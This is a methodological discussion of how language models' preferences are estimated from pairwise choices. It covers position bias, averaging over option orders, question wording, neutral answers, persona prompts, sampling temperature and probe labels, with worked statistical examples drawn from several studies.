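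This reply is partly right. Averaging over two orders is mathematically the same as adding a fixed bonus to one option chosen by coin flip, which is a kind of noise. But the Thurstonian model assumes normal noise, which is usually small and occasionally large, whereas this noise always has the same size. If the bonus is large, choice probabilities stay close to 50% over a wide range of real utility differences and then change quickly, and the model does not fit that pattern well.

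The better held-out fit doesn't show that the model is indifferent either. A model that is never indifferent could still have a strong position bias, picking its preferred option 98% of the time when that option comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. Its answers from a single order would mostly reflect which option came first. Pooled over both orders, 55% of its answers would go to the preferred option, so the majority answer would match its preference and the utilities would predict new majorities better. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of position, so it improves the fit whether or not the model is indifferent.

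Research on human perception has the same problem. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) studied experiments in which people judge, for example, which of two stimuli is stronger. In their model, people are undecided when the difference they perceive falls between two boundaries. If they have to answer anyway, they guess, often with a bias towards one position.

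This shows why forced choices can't settle the question for language models. Suppose one model is undecided whenever its two utility draws differ by less than some amount $\delta$, and always answers "A" in that case. Suppose another is never undecided but adds a bonus of $\delta$ to whichever option is labelled A. Both answer "B" only when B's draw exceeds A's by more than $\delta$, so they give the same answers with the same probabilities for every pair, in both orders. The car example fits both models. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana likewise conclude that two-option data cannot separate judgement from guessing bias, and recommend letting people report that they are undecided.

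Some evidence bears on when position determines a model's choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. When the two portfolios were identical, ten of the twelve models strongly favoured one letter. The favoured letter received, on average, at least 86% of the probability they gave to A and B together. These results fit the idea of a placeholder answer well, because identical options give a model no basis for a preference.

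They then gave the seven open-weight models pairs of different portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times:

| Type of pair | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| Both have equal utility according to the fitted model | 42% |

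Position mattered most when the options were close, as Mazeika and colleagues would expect, and it decided none of the 1,260 clear-cut pairs. But a constant bonus for one position would produce the same pattern, because it can change an answer only when it is larger than the preference between the options.

The results of a hospital planning study are harder to explain as indifference. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3.5 models play a patient, a physician and an operations manager, and choose between ways of running an emergency department. In a few of the pairs, one option had both shorter waits and fewer staffed hours. The smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, picked the worse option in 6 of 30 such comparisons, and in all six the worse option was listed first. If the model preferred shorter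 waits and lower costs at all, position overrode that preference in those six comparisons.

The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, got all 30 right, consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that order effects become rarer as models grow. In pairs that involved a trade-off, however, it chose the same option in both orders only 29% to 61% of the time, depending on the role, though some of this inconsistency comes from random sampling. Boresta and colleagues also tested whether adding waits and hours to position improved predictions of the choices. It clearly did in only two of the six combinations of language model and role. They caution that the inconclusive results do not show indifference.

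### How averaging compresses the gaps

Even if averaging removes the direction of a position bias, it changes the size of the utility gaps. Suppose the true gap between two options is $g$ on the logistic scale, and coming first adds a bonus $b$. With $\Lambda$ for the logistic curve, the average probability of choosing the better option is

$$\bar{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Lambda(g+b) + \Lambda(g-b)\right]$$

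If $g = 1$ and $b = 3$, the two orders give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.119. They average 0.551, which corresponds to an apparent gap of only 0.20. The table shows the same calculation for larger gaps.

| True gap | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Average | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 |
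| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 5.69 |

The better option stays ahead in every row, but small gaps shrink proportionally much more than large ones. A gap of 1 keeps a fifth of its size, while a gap of 8 keeps about 70%. This compression would be appropriate if the model were indifferent between close options, but if the position bonus concealed a preference, the fit would understate that preference.

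The compressed gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If task A is 4 above task B, and B is 4 above task C, each of those gaps appears as 1.86, but the gap between A and C appears as 5.69 rather than their sum, 3.72. No single set of utilities reproduces all three gaps, so the fitted utilities depend partly on how many close and distant pairs the researchers sampled.

The compression harms a ranking mainly when it differs between kinds of item, as it did in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions by position, against 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. It picked its own description over the human one 83% of the time among items it decided the same way in both orders, but only 63% of the time over all trials. Over all trials, Llama appeared to favour its own texts about 20 percentage points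 less than other models' texts. Among the consistently decided items, it favoured its own texts 2 points more.

### Adding a position term

An alternative to averaging is to estimate the position bonus along with the utilities. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, describes the standard version, which Davidson and Beaver introduced in 1977 for cases such as home advantage in sport or the white pieces in chess. In the notation used here, it is

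$$\log \frac{P(x \succ y)}{P(y \succ x)} = s_x - s_y + b\,z$$

where $z$ is 1 if $x$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. In the example with a gap of 1 and a bonus of 3, the log-odds are 4 in one order and −2 in the other. Their average is 1, which is the true gap, and half their difference is 3, which is the bonus. Averaging log-odds thus recovers what averaging probabilities compresses.

Buchanan and Foster use this correction for open-weight models, whose log-odds they can read directly. It is harder to apply to sampled answers, because the observed log-odds are infinite when all the answers agree. If the true probability is 98.2%, ten answers have an 83% chance of being unanimous. Fitting all the pairs together mostly avoids this problem, because it uses thousands of answers to estimate one shared bonus.

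A position term would also help studies that randomise option order. In the earlier example of a task with 15 comparisons, it reduces the standard error from 0.53 to 0.39. Asking in both orders gives the same standard error, but a position term still allows the task to be compared with 15 different tasks. Adding the term requires no new queries if the researchers recorded which task came first in each comparison.

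However, the position term can't recover information that the model's answers never contained. With a utility gap of 1 and a position bonus of 3, an answer carries on average about a third as much information about the gap as it would without the bonus, so the same precision takes about three times as many answers. If the bonus is so large that every answer follows position, the answers contain no information about preference.

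The usual position term also gives every pair the same bonus. Glickman argues that this is often wrong even in chess, since stronger players may make better use of the white pieces, and lets the bonus vary with the average strength of the two players. In language models, the bonus can even change direction. Buchanan and Foster estimated that Qwen 3 8B had a bonus of about 0.3 for the first option on one set of portfolio pairs and about −1.0 on random sets drawn from the same grid. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning before choosing, its bonus rose from 0.17 to 2.63.

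Boresta and colleagues note that removing a fitted order term may not recover a preference that is independent of order. Order also doesn't cause every inconsistency, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found intransitive choices even when the order was fixed. Fitting the utilities with and without a position term would at least show how much they depend on the correction.

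### From the choice prompt to the probe

Gilg and colleagues studied how Gemma-3-27B stores its choice by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They showed the model a pair of tasks in one order and recorded its activations at the end-of-turn token. Then they inserted these into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. This flipped the model's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. When they patched a single layer at a time, the flip rate was near zero up to layer 24, above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and near zero again at layer 35.

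In a follow-up with 200 orderings, they changed the prompt that received the activations:

| Receiving prompt | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| Same tasks and labels | about 84% |
| Same tasks, with "Task A" and "Task B" renamed "Task 1" and "Task 2" | about 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | about 31% |

Gilg and colleagues infer that the activations contain two signals. One is positional and biases the model toward the option in a certain slot, which would explain why 31% of choices flip even when the tasks are new. The other identifies the preferred task and accounts for the remaining 53 percentage points. Renaming the labels has little effect, which suggests that neither signal depends much on the letters.

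The positional signal does not measure order bias, because even an unbiased model would need to track which slot contains its preferred task in order to name it. The division into 31 and 53 points is also uncertain, and Gilg and colleagues call the evidence tentative. If the model preferred the same task in both orders, a signal identifying only that task would leave the choice unchanged, so any flip would have to come from position. Some of the drop from 84% to 31% could therefore occur because the positional signal works less well in an unfamiliar prompt.

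The utility probes read a prompt with only one task, so option order can affect them only through their labels. What a probe can learn from an order effect depends on how the researchers handled order.

If a program always listed recipes before maths problems and the model favoured the first option, the recipes' fitted utilities would be too high, and a probe could predict that error from the topic. Random ordering prevents this because a task's text is unrelated to how often the task comes first, so the remaining errors can only lower the probe's score.

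Averaging over both orders also removes the inflation, but not the compression. If position decides more of the comparisons between maths problems than between recipes, the fitted gaps among the maths problems will be too small relative to those among the recipes. A second run would compress the gaps in the same way, and a probe could learn the compressed gaps along with everything else the activations reveal about the topic.

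## Question wording, answer format and context

Two options can be presented in only two orders, so researchers can ask in both and average the results. They can't test every wording of the question or everything that might come before it, and there are also several ways to let the model answer. Wording, answer format and context can all change a fitted utility, though not every change is an error.

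Changing "Which do you prefer?" to "Which do you like more?" doesn't change the question's meaning, so for most purposes any resulting change in the utilities is an error. A change caused by a new answer format is harder to interpret, because adding a "no preference" option may collect information that a forced choice discards. A new context, such as telling the model that it is a mathematician, may change what the model prefers, and if it does, the measured utilities should change too.

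### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested how much superficial changes to the questions affect the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They also varied the capitals, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, changed the option labels, and rephrased the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" For each test, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the utilities from every pair of versions. They present the results as heatmaps and describe the agreement as strong for both models and every kind of change.

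This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on one particular wording. But the 500 outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any wording will put those two in the same order. The correlation can be high largely because of easy pairs like this one, even if many close pairs switch order.

If two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders is

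$$\text{share reversed} = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.95, 10% of pairs are reversed, or about 12,600 of the 124,750 pairs that 500 outcomes can form. The next table breaks down these reversals by the gap between the two outcomes' utilities, measured in standard deviations of the utilities.

| Gap under the first wording | Chance that the second wording reverses the order |
|---|---|
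| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | under 0.01% |

The correlation is also lower within any group of similar outcomes. If it is 0.95 overall and each set of utilities is scaled to a variance of 1, then 0.05 of the variance in each set is specific to its wording. Suppose that among outcomes in which the model receives a gift, the wording-specific variance is still 0.05, but the part shared by the two wordings has a standard deviation of only 0.3. The correlation among the gifts is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.05), or 0.64. This lower figure is the relevant one for judging whether a model would rather have a kayak or a horse.

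Quantities derived from the utilities can be even less stable than the utilities themselves. Mazeika and colleagues estimate how many lives in one group GPT-4o would trade for one life in another by fitting utility as a logarithmic function of the number of people. If the utility of saving $N$ people is $a \ln N$ plus a constant for their group, and two groups' constants differ by $c$, the exchange rate is $e^{c/a}$. If $a$ is 0.2, a wording change that shifts one constant by 0.3 multiplies the exchange rate by 4.5. The same change would hardly affect a correlation over 500 varied outcomes.

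As a baseline, Mazeika and colleagues generated random utilities and showed that these did not correlate with the real ones. Two unrelated sets of 500 numbers have a correlation of about zero, give or take 0.045, so even a model that could only distinguish good news from disasters would easily beat this baseline. A second run with identical wording would be a better baseline, because it would show how much the utilities differ between runs without any rewording.

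In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had language models choose between pairs of films from a list of 200, identified only by title and year, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the choices. To test the effect of wording, they gave four models 4,000 comparisons under each of four questions, about 40 per film. Three questions asked which film the model preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. The fourth asked which film it would recommend to a general audience. They also repeated the standard question in five separate runs on each of eight models. The table gives the range of average rank correlations across models.

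| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same question, separate runs | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| "Prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste" | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Those three questions and the general-audience question | about 0.26 to 0.31 |

Swapping one near-synonym for another changed the ranking little more than rerunning the same question. Jee and Shaw set the temperature to zero, and the models repeated their answer to the same comparison at least 96% of the time on average, so the separate runs probably disagreed mainly because they sampled different pairs and orders. Wording could still have a small effect, since the first row covers eight models and the second only four. Whatever the cause, a rank correlation of 0.86 means that roughly one pair of films in six changes order.

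The general-audience question changes the wording only slightly, but it is about what to recommend rather than what the model prefers. A person can prefer an obscure art film and recommend a comedy to strangers without being inconsistent. The low correlation in the last row therefore isn't a sign of unstable preferences, though it does show how much a label depends on the question. Under the standard question, GPT-5.4 picked critically acclaimed films that few people had seen over box-office hits in 88% of direct comparisons. A probe trained on those scores could predict them well by detecting critical acclaim, but would probably do much worse on scores from the recommendation question.

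Wording can matter far more when researchers rely on a single question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of two moral dilemmas. In one, a person asks whether to pull a lever that will decide how many people die. The 2026 study then tested four versions of the prompt on four OpenAI models, with 100 answers for each combination, and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. The original prompt asks for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), and the study raises the possibility that this framing triggers refusals. Its author concludes that no version of the prompt has privileged access to what researchers want to measure.

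These are yes-or-no answers to two dilemmas, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to fitted utilities. A fitted utility depends on many comparisons, so a quirk of wording that affects only one of them has little influence on it. But if the wording favours the same item in every comparison, fitting a scale doesn't remove the bias. For example, if the word "select" made a model lean towards practical objects, it would choose the kayak more often over almost every other item.

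A model's familiarity with an answer format may also affect its answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on value questions with numbered answers, then tested them with the original template and four variants that changed the framing, labels or order. The training still had a visible effect under several templates, but measured agreement with the intended values depended somewhat on the template. The study suggests that results for one variant may have differed because it required a letter where the training had used numbers. The study measured agreement with particular values, not utilities.

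### Letting a model decline to choose

Adding a neutral answer to a forced choice can make an apparent preference disappear. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries, three times in each direction, using two rating scales. One scale had four points, each favouring one country, and the other had five, with "No preference" in the middle.

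On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it answered "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model largely constructs its answers in response to the format, and that researchers may be mistaking an effect of the test for deep biases in the model. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities and exchange rates, so this was not an exact replication.

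The same small difference in utility can produce both results, a uniform score when there is a neutral option and a clear ranking when there isn't. For example, if a model's utilities for saving lives in two countries differ by 0.5 on the Thurstonian scale, and it answers "no preference" whenever the two draws are within 3 of each other, it would give the neutral answer 99% of the time. Without that option, it would pick the country with the higher utility 69% of the time.

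The neutral answers may also hide a preference. Developers train chatbots to avoid certain value judgements, and "no preference" between nationalities is a safe answer. Jee and Shaw defend forced choices for this reason, citing research in which models trained to appear neutral still showed biased associations when they had to choose. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, hold that the forced choice creates the preference. GPT-4o's answers in the two formats aren't enough to establish which view is right. They are also weak evidence of how often GPT-4o would decline to choose between a kayak and a horse, because nationality is an unusually sensitive subject.

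Neutral answers are common on other questions too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models compared pairs of values in the abstract and also chose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, from which the researchers inferred which values the models favored. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model.

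Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values separately from the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, leaving out all neutral answers, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both the comparisons and the dilemmas forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when only the comparisons allowed neutral answers. They attribute the rise to the neutral option removing weak comparisons and leaving those in which the model has a firm view. When both allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because the dilemmas yielded too few decisive answers to support a ranking.

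The collapse makes sense given how few pairs remain once neutral answers are excluded. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model gives a neutral answer to 95% of them, only six are left, too few to connect all 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues measured win rates and Elo ratings (a chess rating system), so their correlations don't apply directly to Thurstonian utilities, but anyone who fits utilities to data with neutral answers must also decide how to handle those answers.

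That decision can change a utility gap severalfold. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times, choosing option A three times, option B once and neither 16 times. With the noise term set to 1, three common treatments give these results:

| Treatment of the 16 neutral answers | Fitted gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| Leave them out, so A wins 3 of 4 | 0.67 |
| Count each as half a win for both, so A wins 11 of 20 | 0.13 |
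| Fit a zone of indifference around zero | 0.30 |

The last treatment assumes that the model answers "neither" whenever the two utility draws are within a distance $\delta$ of each other. The model then chooses A with probability $\Phi(d-\delta)$ and B with probability $\Phi(-d-\delta)$, where $d$ is the gap. Setting these to 15% and 5% gives a gap of 0.30 and a $\delta$ of 1.34. This treatment uses all the answers, but it assumes that a neutral answer means the options are close. Even this treatment gives the wrong gap if the model answers "Depends" because the question lacks a necessary detail or to avoid a sensitive subject.

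A forced-choice format never collects neutral answers, so researchers don't have to decide how to score them. The fitted utilities can still be right as predictions of forced choices, but a utility gap of 0.5 between two countries could come from a model that would nearly always decline to rank them if it could.

### Ratings, explanations and prices

Other format changes leave the model free to choose but ask for a different kind of answer. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human survey data.

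They also asked the models to judge 600 pairs of job cover letters. For each pair, GPT-4o had rewritten the same original letter in two opposite cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Rating each letter separately, instead of comparing the two, had effects of 0.03 to 0.17 on the researchers' normalised measure, depending on the style. Asking for reasons before the rating had effects of up to 0.77. Utilities from quick one-letter answers may therefore not be comparable with utilities from models that reason first. But the experiment measured average ratings, so it doesn't show how much a full set of utilities would change.

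Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether two question formats give consistent dollar values. They gave six models a description of what a user wants and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One format asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The other presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. If a model answers the first format with $300 for one room and $380 for another, and the second format offers both rooms at the same price, it should answer that the second room's price would have to rise by $80.

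Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times per model and used statistical tests that allow for random variation. Depending on the model, answers in the two formats disagreed in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the model clearly favoured opposite options in the two formats. The researchers also fitted a single set of dollar values to all the answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

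Repeating the questions would not remove the persistent part of these errors, which corresponds to the systematic error $b$ in a fitted utility. A study that used only one of the two formats would not detect this error, because the answers within that format could be perfectly consistent.

Their study used one fixed wording for each kind of question, so it did not test paraphrases. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences in dollars, which may be harder to do consistently than choosing between two options, so the inconsistency among a model's own forced choices could be smaller.

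### Context that may change the preference

The prompt can also contain material unrelated to the choice. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions after long records of software work from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Utilities with and without this material were highly correlated. They also tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes at ten points as they revealed more of the record. For GPT-4o mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which they describe as minimal drift. If those slopes are per step, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 by the last point, on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. That is small compared with the gap between very different outcomes, but large enough to reorder similar ones.

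The purpose of a text, unlike a software log, could be a reason to choose differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the effect of changing the purpose with that of paraphrasing. Llama 3.3 70B chose between pairs of 15 countries on six traits in five contexts, including a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. It gave 20 answers for each combination, balanced for order, or 63,000 in total. The researchers then repeated the experiment with every context and task line reworded. Changing the context shifted the choices far more than rewording did. Llama was the most context-sensitive of the open-weight models they tested, so the difference may be smaller in others.

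Gilg and colleagues report an even smaller effect from a generic instruction. Their default condition has no persona prompt. To check that this was not unusual, they remeasured Gemma-3-27B's utilities on 200 tasks after adding "You are a helpful assistant." The new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.975. In Gilg's earlier write-up, repeated runs with the same prompt correlated at 0.94. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but they give no reason to think that the added sentence changed Gemma's preferences.

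A different short instruction can change the fitted utilities almost completely. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg used prompts that stated a taste, such as a passion for cheese or a love of cats, along with negative versions. Utilities fitted under these prompts correlated with the default ones at only 0.11. At that level, nearly half of all pairs change order, almost as many as between two unrelated rankings. The correlation was higher when the prompt and the task conflicted, as when a model told to hate cheese was given a maths problem about cheese, because Gemma still liked maths.

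The drop to 0.11 is not evidence of poor reliability, because the prompts told Gemma what to like and its choices followed. Random error can't explain a change this large. The probe trained on default utilities also partly tracked the new ones, so the change was visible in the activations as well as in the answers. Whether a model told to love cheese really prefers it or is only following an instruction is a separate question.

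Giving a model a persona also changes its fitted utilities. When Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for seven characters, including the default assistant, no two sets correlated above 0.51, and the evil character's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. The persona prompts describe tastes in detail. For example, the mathematician's prompt calls creative writing a waste of time, and writing a scene for a romantic comedy was one of that character's three least preferred tasks.

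But stating a model's preferences in the prompt doesn't always make its choices match them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt and presented the dilemmas again. Agreement between the ranking and the choices rarely improved and often fell, and it fell consistently for Claude models. Researchers therefore have to measure how a given context affects the utilities, because they can't infer the effect from the prompt's text.

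### One prompt or an average of prompts

It can be hard to tell whether a prompt change only rewords the task or also changes the model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* combined answers from four versions of each system prompt, which differed in wording and in whether they gave the model a role. For jokes, one version told the model that it was a professional comedian with refined taste in humour. The researchers designed the versions to keep the meaning of the task the same, but a comedian with refined taste might rank jokes differently from a chatbot with no role. The pooled answers would then mix two sets of preferences.

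When the wordings really do mean the same thing, pooling them is useful. The utility of item $i$ under wording $p$ can be written as

$$u_{ip} = m_i + d_{ip}$$

where $m_i$ is the item's average over all suitable wordings and $d_{ip}$ is the shift that this wording causes. A study with one wording includes the whole shift in its labels. Averaging over $K$ independently chosen wordings divides the variance of the shift by $K$. If two single wordings would correlate at 0.95 without any random error, two separate averages of four wordings each would correlate at 0.987.

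Researchers can vary the wording without running more queries by assigning one of several wordings at random to each comparison, as they already do with option order. If they record which wording they used each time, they can also check whether some items did better under one wording than another. Fifteen comparisons per task are too few to check single tasks this way, but enough to check topics with hundreds of tasks.

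Averaging over contexts that change the preference makes much less sense. If a harmful request has a utility of −2 for the default assistant and 2 for the evil character, its average is 0, the same as for a task to which both are indifferent. The average describes neither character, and it would change if the researchers used the evil prompt more often. It would also be a poor target for a probe, because each activation comes from a single context. Gilg avoided this mismatch by recording activations under the same system prompt that produced the utilities.

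The meaning of a label therefore depends on the prompts used to produce it. With a single template, as in Gilg's write-up, the label measures how strongly Gemma-3-27B, without a persona, tends to pick a task over others when told to choose one and complete it. With several templates, the label is an average over their wordings, weighted by how often each was used. The results of Mazeika and colleagues and of Jee and Shaw make it reasonable to extend a broad ranking to close paraphrases, but they don't justify extending it to ratings, prices or other personas, or trusting the order of two items with nearly equal utilities.

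Like option order, question wording can affect a probe only through its labels. Scoring the same probe against labels from a second wording would show how much of its accuracy depends on the first wording.

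## Sampling temperature and repeated answers

A language model's answers vary between draws even when the wording, order and context stay fixed, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Researchers often try to average out this randomness by asking the same question several times, but this helps less than one would expect from the number of answers.

### What temperature does to a one-letter answer

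Before producing a token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The software divides each logit by the temperature $T$ and converts the results into probabilities. If only the letters A and B are in play, and the logit for A is higher by $d$, then

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\ell_A/T}}{e^{\ell_A/T}+e^{\ell_B/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

With $d = 1$, the model answers A 62% of the time at a temperature of 2, 73% at 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

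This is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. If $d$ is the difference between two items' scores, fitting the answers recovers every score divided by $T$. At a temperature of 0.5, items with scores of 0, 1 and 5 come out as 0, 2 and 10, apart from sampling error. This rescaling doesn't change a Pearson correlation, so a probe would do equally well on either set. A Thurstonian fit gives nearly the same result because its curve has nearly the same shape.

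Pairwise accuracy depends on temperature if the test uses single sampled answers. If every utility gap were 1, a probe that always identified the preferred item would match 73% of answers at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5.

The rescaling argument fails when choices become nearly deterministic. At a temperature of zero, the item with a score of 5 beats the other two every time, and so would an item with a score of 1.1. The answers therefore give the order of the items but not the distances between them, and the fit has no finite solution without a penalty. Using the number of wins as the utility would give the three items 0, 1 and 2, which correlate with the true scores at 0.945 even though the ranking is perfect.

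Temperature also does more than rescale the utilities when position affects the answer and researchers average over both orders. The next table uses the earlier example, with a true gap of 1 and a bonus of 3 for the option that comes first. The last column multiplies the apparent gap by the temperature, which would give 1 in every row if temperature only rescaled the utilities.

| Temperature | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Average | Apparent gap × temperature |
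|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.1% | 33.9% | 56.5% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1.8% | 50.9% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

At low temperatures, a real preference smaller than the position bonus looks like a tie, while a larger one looks like a certain win. Setting the temperature to zero to remove noise therefore makes the compression from averaging worse.

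### Why ten identical answers are weak evidence

Many of the logit gaps are much larger than 1. With a gap of $d = 6$ and a temperature of 1, the model answers A 99.75% of the time, so ten answers are all A about 97.5% of the time.

| Gap between the logits | Chance of answering A | Chance that ten answers are all A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 28% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 62% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 97.5% |
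| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

Ten identical answers make a gap of 1 unlikely but hardly distinguish a gap of 3 from one of 10. With a gap of 6, researchers would have to ask about 400 times, on average, to get one B. A higher temperature would help, because B would come up more often. An answer sampled at temperature 2.5 carries about five times as much information about the size of this gap as one sampled at temperature 1. But high temperatures also make the model produce tokens other than A and B more often.

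Repeating a question reduces only the error that comes from sampling. If one wording happens to favour A, all ten answers share that tilt. A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance in answers about a pair that comes from differences between prompts (wordings and orders) rather than from sampling. Then $K$ answers to one prompt are worth

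$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

answers to separate, randomly chosen prompts. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten answers are worth 1.8, and if $\rho$ is 0.9, they are worth 1.1.

Mazeika and colleagues collected about 700 answers per outcome, compared with about 15 comparisons per task in Gilg's write-up. But those 700 answers come from only about 72 different prompts (36 rivals in two orders each), with ten answers per prompt. For pairs in which the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the other nine answers add almost nothing. The larger study's utilities are still more precise, but probably by much less than the raw counts suggest.

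Greedy decoding is an extreme case that makes repeated answers agree almost by construction. Mahajan and colleagues set the temperature to zero and argue that their value rankings are therefore highly stable across identical runs and reflect genuine propensities of the model. They are right about the stability, but it isn't evidence of genuine propensities, since a model that always answered A would be just as stable. They have a better safeguard in presenting every ordered pair of values to the model in five differently worded templates.

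Jee and Shaw tested the stability of single answers and of rankings separately. For single answers, they showed each model the same film comparisons ten times at a temperature of zero and required at least 95% consistency on average. A model could meet that standard and still produce different rankings in separate runs, because each run may sample different pairs and orders.

### Reading the probabilities directly

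Researchers with access to the logits don't need to sample one-letter answers. A single pass through the model gives $d$ exactly for that prompt, whereas ten sampled answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.7 when $d = 1$. Researchers can also use the logits to distinguish a gap of 6 from a gap of 10, which is very hard to do by sampling.

The method has some practical difficulties. The model may spread its answer over several tokens, such as "A" with and without a leading space, so researchers have to add up the probabilities of those tokens and decide how to handle the probability of a refusal. Many commercial services don't reveal the logits at all. The choice of fit also matters more, because least squares on the log-odds gives the difference between gaps of 10 and 12 the same weight as the difference between 0 and 2, even though the first has almost no effect on what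 the model chooses.

The probabilities may not be stable either. One reader of the work by Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-4o mini the same prompt, a choice between money and saving a life. The probabilities were sometimes about 60–40 in favour of the money and sometimes about 90–10 in favour of the life, a shift of 2.6 in log-odds, which seems too large for rounding errors alone. Mazeika tried the same prompt, got over 95% for the life and reported nearly identical results across runs. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) points out that greedy decoding doesn't guarantee repeatable answers either.

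A probability applies only to the prompt that produced it, even if it is perfectly stable, so researchers who can read probabilities should use the queries they save to test more pairs, wordings and orders.

### What the temperature tests found

Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and ten answers per prompt for most of their experiments. To check these settings, they refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with other temperatures and numbers of answers. The fitted means correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. The number of answers affected the estimates more than temperature did, particularly for GPT-4o.

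The rescaling argument predicts this high correlation, which is good evidence that temperature does not reorder a broad set of outcomes for these two models. But the correlation covers only the means, not the fitted variances or the sizes of the gaps, and, as with the wording tests, it can hide changes among similar outcomes. Both models come from OpenAI and answered with a single letter, so the test doesn't show how temperature affects a model that reasons before answering.

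Repeated answers add almost no information when a model strongly prefers one option, but active learning concentrates on close pairs, where repeats are more useful. This is consistent with the greater sensitivity to the number of answers. If a model chooses each option half the time regardless of order, the share of answers for one option has a standard error of 35 percentage points with one answer per order and 11 points with ten.

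Other studies also found that temperature has little effect on rankings, though they ranked different things. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* repeated its comparisons of 15 countries on Llama 3.3 70B at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The rankings had correlations of at least 0.976 with those at temperature 1.0, and countries moved by about half a place or less on average. Context still affected the choices, which differed significantly between contexts in 25 to 31 of 60 tests at the lower temperatures, compared with 22 at 1.0. *GYROval* compared a temperature of zero with the developers' recommended settings in eleven models and found no significant differences. Its rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 on the benchmark's two axes compare the order of the models, so they don't show whether each model's preferences among items stayed the same.

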